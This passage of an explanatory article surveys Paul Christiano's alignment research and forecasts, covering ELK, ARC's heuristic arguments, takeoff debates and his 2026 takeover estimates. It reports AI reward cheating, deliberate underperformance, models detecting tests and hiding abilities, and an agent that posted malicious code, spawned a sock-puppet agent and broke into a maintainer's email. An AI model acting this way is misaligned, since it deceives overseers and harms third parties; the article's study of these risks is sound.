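Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, has argued for a more gradual approach. In his blog post *Alignment is not solved*, he describes automated alignment researchers emerging through many small improvements to existing models, so that developers could improve their safeguards along with the models. He acknowledges that progress might stall on skills that are hard to evaluate, such as knowing which research is worth doing.

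The disagreement is partly about how strange an AI's knowledge will be. If people can understand most of that knowledge with some help, Leike's approach has a good chance and much of the ELK problem may never come up. In his 2021 Q&A, Christiano listed what people can verify and how "alien" an AI's knowledge will be among the really important questions that still needed a proper write-up.

Good behavior so far doesn't settle those questions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, considered most current language models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Christiano designed his standard for this situation.

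In 2022, Nate Soares, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, argued that most alignment research, including Christiano's, missed the hardest part of the problem. He expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its good behavior, so a system could suddenly become far more capable and stop being aligned. A truthful reporter trained before such a jump might no longer work after it.

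In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano disagreed that researchers would get so little chance to learn from failures. He argued that they could almost certainly produce and study, in the laboratory, models that cheat for reward. If deceptive alignment turned out to be a real problem, he thought there was a more than 50% chance that they could study that too. He thought the existing arguments showed that deceptive alignment was plausible, but not that it was 90% likely.

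Christiano has since moved somewhat closer to the critics who prefer practical work. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that in 2016 he had underrated scientific understanding compared with inventing new methods, and that research aimed at understanding should now make up the large majority of alignment research.

He still defends spending some effort on fundamentally new methods before the current ones fail. When they fail, he expects people to have months or years to respond, with much of their attention on immediate threats. He also doubts that the failure will teach them much. In his view, the only difference between a model that tries to hack the AI company Hugging Face for reward and one that tries to take over the US government may be how smart they are.

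### From the ELK prize to explaining networks

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new approaches to ELK. It received 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem, and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000.

ARC then turned to what it called heuristic arguments, which estimate what a computation will do by working through its parts. Suppose a component of a circuit outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and each input is 1 half the time. With no other information, a sensible estimate is that it outputs 1 a quarter of the time. If someone notices that both inputs are copies of the same signal, the estimate rises to half. ARC wants to make estimates like this for entire neural networks, with a computer finding the relevant relationships.

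This could help with the SmartVault even if nobody can translate the predictor's concepts into human terms. In ordinary training examples, the predicted video shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a new plan produces the same picture for a different reason, the earlier explanation will no longer account for it, and the system can raise an alarm.

Christiano described the current plan as resting on two bets. The first is that every computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Mathematicians and physicists have repeatedly explained results that at first looked like coincidences. The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds.

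The explanations would not have to make sense to a person. For example, ARC wants to predict how often a chess program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing many games would take. If the program deliberately played badly in some positions, its predicted chance of winning there should drop, even though the explanation would not mention what the program was trying to do.

ARC is far from this goal. It has published AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. One, which picks out the second-largest of ten numbers, has 432 parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC's standard requires more than a rough description of what a network does,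 and Christiano doubted that other interpretability methods could meet it for these models either.

He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He estimated that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a relative 2% or so, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the second bet is wrong, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. This is a much clearer test than the search for a method with no plausible failure story, which could continue indefinitely.

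### Christiano's view of current methods

Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He thought companies could still cause a takeover by using the methods badly, even if the methods could work in principle.

A commenter found this too generous. The commenter argued that most of what companies call alignment is just more reinforcement learning in situations loosely associated with good behavior, and that recent security incidents had happened at about the same rate across models even though companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano replied that he did count adjustments to training as an existing method, and that companies could push current methods much harder than they had.

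Current safeguards leave dangerous behavior in place. At a lecture in November 2026, Christiano described a Claude agent that had posted malicious code on GitHub during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the agent created a second agent, which posed as a user to persuade the code's maintainer to accept the request, and that the first agent broke into the maintainer's email. Field also reports that Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary band-aid.

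In September, Christiano wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment. Two months later, he told Patel that fixing flawed rewards and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. According to Patel's summary, Christiano hoped AI systems would work out the rest during an intelligence explosion, and thought no single current approach had more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

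## Whether he was wrong about a gradual takeoff

Christiano's hope that AI systems will help solve alignment depends on how much time passes between useful AI and overwhelmingly powerful AI. He used to think the transition would probably take several years, with the whole economy changing along the way. Critics thought it would be much more sudden, and by November 2026 he was warning that it might take only a few months.

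### What "slow" meant

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, and at that rate it would take more than 23 years to double. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean four years of growth at about six times the current rate.

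Christiano argued that worse versions of a technology usually come first and are already useful. Before anyone builds an AI that can do all of an engineer's work, someone will probably build one that can do half of it, and companies will pay a lot for that. For AI to go straight from modest influence to overwhelming power, developers would have to skip the weaker versions, or those versions would have to be nearly worthless. He thought this unlikely but possible, and in early 2022 he gave a "hard" takeoff a 30% chance.

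A slow takeoff could still be very fast by ordinary standards. If each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before, a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling. Growth is smooth throughout, but the one-year doubling is complete three years after the four-year doubling ends.

Critics who think Christiano promised a long and orderly transition are mistaken. In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he expected AI to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable in years, not decades, and saw "a real chance that it's months". He also agreed that an AI catastrophe might look like an abrupt coup, and that there might be no agreement about the danger beforehand.

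### The debate with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky, who debated Christiano on this in 2021, expected AI to have little effect on economic growth until shortly before it became overwhelmingly powerful. He thought regulation and slow-moving institutions would keep early systems out of much of the economy. He also expected sharp jumps in ability, partly by analogy with humans, who became far more capable than other primates in a short time by evolutionary standards.

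Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble turning this into a bet. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky listed events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a doubling of the world economy in four years before the world ends. Christiano offered a 25% chance that automation would produce four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045. Four years of 10% growth would enlarge the economy by only 46%, so this is a lower bar than the doubling in his definition of a slow takeoff. He said he would give a higher probability with a later deadline. But he admitted that the bet was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky would win only once the end of the world looked close.

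In his 2022 reply, Christiano objected to the idea that AI would cross a threshold and then rapidly improve itself, and he called Yudkowsky's confidence in sharp jumps "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He expected AI systems to do research much as people do and to get gradually better at it. He thought that by the time they could double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He doubted that an AI would hide its abilities while waiting for a chance to strike, since training favors systems that do impressive things.

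A critical review of the reply on the Alignment Forum challenged each of these points. The reviewer thought AI still lacked several important features of human thinking, and that discovering one could suddenly speed up progress. The reviewer also argued that an AI trained in a field with plenty of data could do impressive work there while deliberately failing in a field with little data, and that AI research might speed up much more than alignment research because success is easier to specify in AI research.

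The reviewer also argued that smooth progress can accelerate suddenly. For example, suppose AI capabilities are on course to double in 32 months. Developers then switch to a system designed for self-improvement, which starts at the same level but doubles its capabilities in eight months. Ability doesn't jump on the day of the switch, but anyone planning around the old trend now has a quarter of the time they expected. Christiano could be right that progress is continuous and still wrong about how much warning people will get.

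### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to put numbers on a disagreement about AI's progress in mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives high-school students six problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests.

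Christiano scored the bet by comparing the probabilities that each of them had given to the actual outcome:

- If an AI won gold, the ratio would be 16/8 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. A factor of two is worth one bit, since log₂(2) = 1.
- If no AI did, the ratio would be 92/84, or about 1.10, in Christiano's favor. This is worth log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits.

Someone who had trusted them equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, but would trust Christiano only about 10% more than Yudkowsky without one. The changes differ in size because both men expected no gold. One commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable than 2, since neither had put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed that people needn't change their trust by the full amount.

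He also wrote how a gold would change his own views. His estimate for transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his estimate for a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. If the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, his estimates would rise less. He warned that the bet would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on AI for proving theorems.

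Before the 2025 contest, Christiano commented on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, to explain how he would judge the result. He wrote that public progress in mathematics had been "near the 90th percentile of what I expected". He had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover might get lucky in a year with a low gold cutoff, and had thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems.

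In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, earning 35 of 42 points, exactly enough for gold. Both models failed on the sixth, a hard combinatorics problem. Yudkowsky won the bet, although Christiano was right to doubt that AI would solve the hardest problem. A commenter under the original post reported that the prediction market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

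Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal was less informative than it looked. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rated the difficulty of the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and the sixth at 50. AI systems had solved a problem rated 30 earlier that year and one rated 40 in 2024. The contest therefore had no problem in the range where a modest new ability would have shown up. Epoch AI still considered the models' reliability an advance, since each had only one submission and made no logical errors on the five problems.

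This is a good argument about what people learned in July 2025, but it doesn't make Christiano's 2022 forecast more accurate. If AI could already solve such problems before the contest, progress had outpaced his forecast even earlier. But winning a contest is very different from transforming the economy, and one bit is weak evidence about the speed of a takeoff.

### His estimates in 2026

Christiano's forecasts have become much more urgent since the bet, although he was not always estimating the same thing.

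| Date | What he was estimating | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% |
| 2023 | AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a huge array of solar collectors around the sun | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
| 2023 | An AI takeover, with no deadline | 22% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three |
| November 2026 | An AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
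| November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, if developers do not slow down | About 1 in 3 |

In September, Christiano stressed that his figures were a rough statement of belief and did not come from a precise model. They imply that the risk will grow, because a steady 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years. Reaching 15% after a first year at 4% requires about 6% in each of the next two years.

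It is hard to tell how much his estimate rose by November. In relative terms, 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1%. But he told Patel that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down much.

His main short-term worry is that AI will take over AI research. OpenAI had predicted it might be able to fully automate this research within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. He wrote that the six months after full automation might bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That would be at least 18 times the average pace since 2017.

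These estimates combine views about when a takeoff will start and how fast it will go. A person could expect transformative AI next year but a gradual takeoff, or a sudden takeoff in 2060. In the discussion of the Olympiad bet, one commenter noted that people often confused the two views because Christiano had seemed to expect both a late start and a smooth takeoff. Much of the change in his forecasts is about when the takeoff will start.

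Christiano has also become more worried about the speed of takeoff. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he described AI going from fairly moderate effects to being superhuman in just a few months. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a transition to superintelligence that looks smooth. Mowshowitz also thought that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

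### The case for pausing now

Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets, because he thinks stopping later could be much harder. During an intelligence explosion, a US company might discover that it is losing control of its models. It could stop training them, but if an adversary had already stolen the models or the methods for building them, the adversary would continue development. The United States would then have to choose between continuing work it considered unsafe and letting the adversary move ahead. Gibbs reports that Christiano called this scenario one of the most likely ways to end up in an extremely bad situation.

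In his Toronto lectures in November, he described slowing down as "not training GPT-7" or other bigger, smarter models, and warned that "our brakes are not good enough".

Accounts differ on how long the pause should last. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes a pause on certain kinds of algorithmic progress until security has improved substantially. Mowshowitz says Christiano wants it to last until both security and alignment are ready. That could take far longer, because companies know much more about protecting secrets than about controlling superintelligence.

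One difficulty with the proposal is competition, which Christiano himself said pushes companies to continue even when they see problems. If companies kept buying chips during a pause, it could also create the kind of overhang he warned about when defending RLHF. Another objection appears in the subtitle of *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026): "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." But waiting for wider understanding is risky if Christiano is right that superintelligence could be less than a year away.

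### How the forecast has held up

Christiano's view of takeoff was that capabilities would improve smoothly, the economy would change first, and people would have some time to react. The evidence for these three claims differs.

Capabilities have improved fairly smoothly so far. In 2025, METR found that the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to a chapter heading in Patel's interview, METR said in November 2026 that AI progress had doubled. That is an acceleration, but not the sudden leap in ability that Yudkowsky expected. It resembles the reviewer's example, in which ability never jumps but the time left shrinks.

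Progress was hard to predict even though it was smooth. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most experts and professional forecasters had expected slower progress. Todd's own forecast, which extended existing trends, was also too slow. But the methods he had expected to drive progress, such as reinforcement learning and giving models more time to think, all kept working. This supports Christiano's view that AI could advance without a completely new approach. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argued that many people who shortened their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier.

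The claim that the economy would change first looks much weaker. World output is still growing far too slowly to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived within a year and quickly transformed the economy, the takeoff would almost certainly be fast by Christiano's own definition. He puts the chance of superintelligence that soon at about one in three if developers don't slow down. That is slightly more than the 30% chance he gave a hard takeoff in 2022, even without counting the chance of a fast takeoff in later years. This is an inference from his numbers, and he has not said he was wrong to expect a slow takeoff.

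One reason may be that AI can help with AI research before it can do most other jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the host rejected the idea that systems like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, and argued that their limited ability to learn held back their productivity. According to Patel's summary of the November interview, Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could become too capable for people to control. Such a system would not have to transform the wider economy first. Weaker AI did come first and was useful, as Christiano predicted, but it has not yet produced anything close to the growth he expected.

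If the AI researcher Ege Erdil is right, a four-year doubling of economic output could still come before an intelligence explosion. Erdil, who debated the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, gave only about a 20% chance to an explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Patel reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of such an explosion above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027.

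People did get several years of warning from weaker systems, but Christiano doubts they are ready. He told Patel that companies' risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to notice when things started to go wrong. Testing is also becoming less reliable, because AI systems can detect tests and change their behavior. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that good behavior in a test may not carry over to real use.

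His 2022 prediction about alignment research is becoming testable. If AI is responsible for much of the faster progress METR reported, it should also be greatly speeding up alignment research. In September 2026, Christiano still cited the "continued difficulty of alignment" as a reason to think the danger was close.

Christiano never assumed that people would use their time well. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that in 2019 he had given humanity about even odds of rising to a new, very high-stakes challenge, and that COVID had made him less confident.
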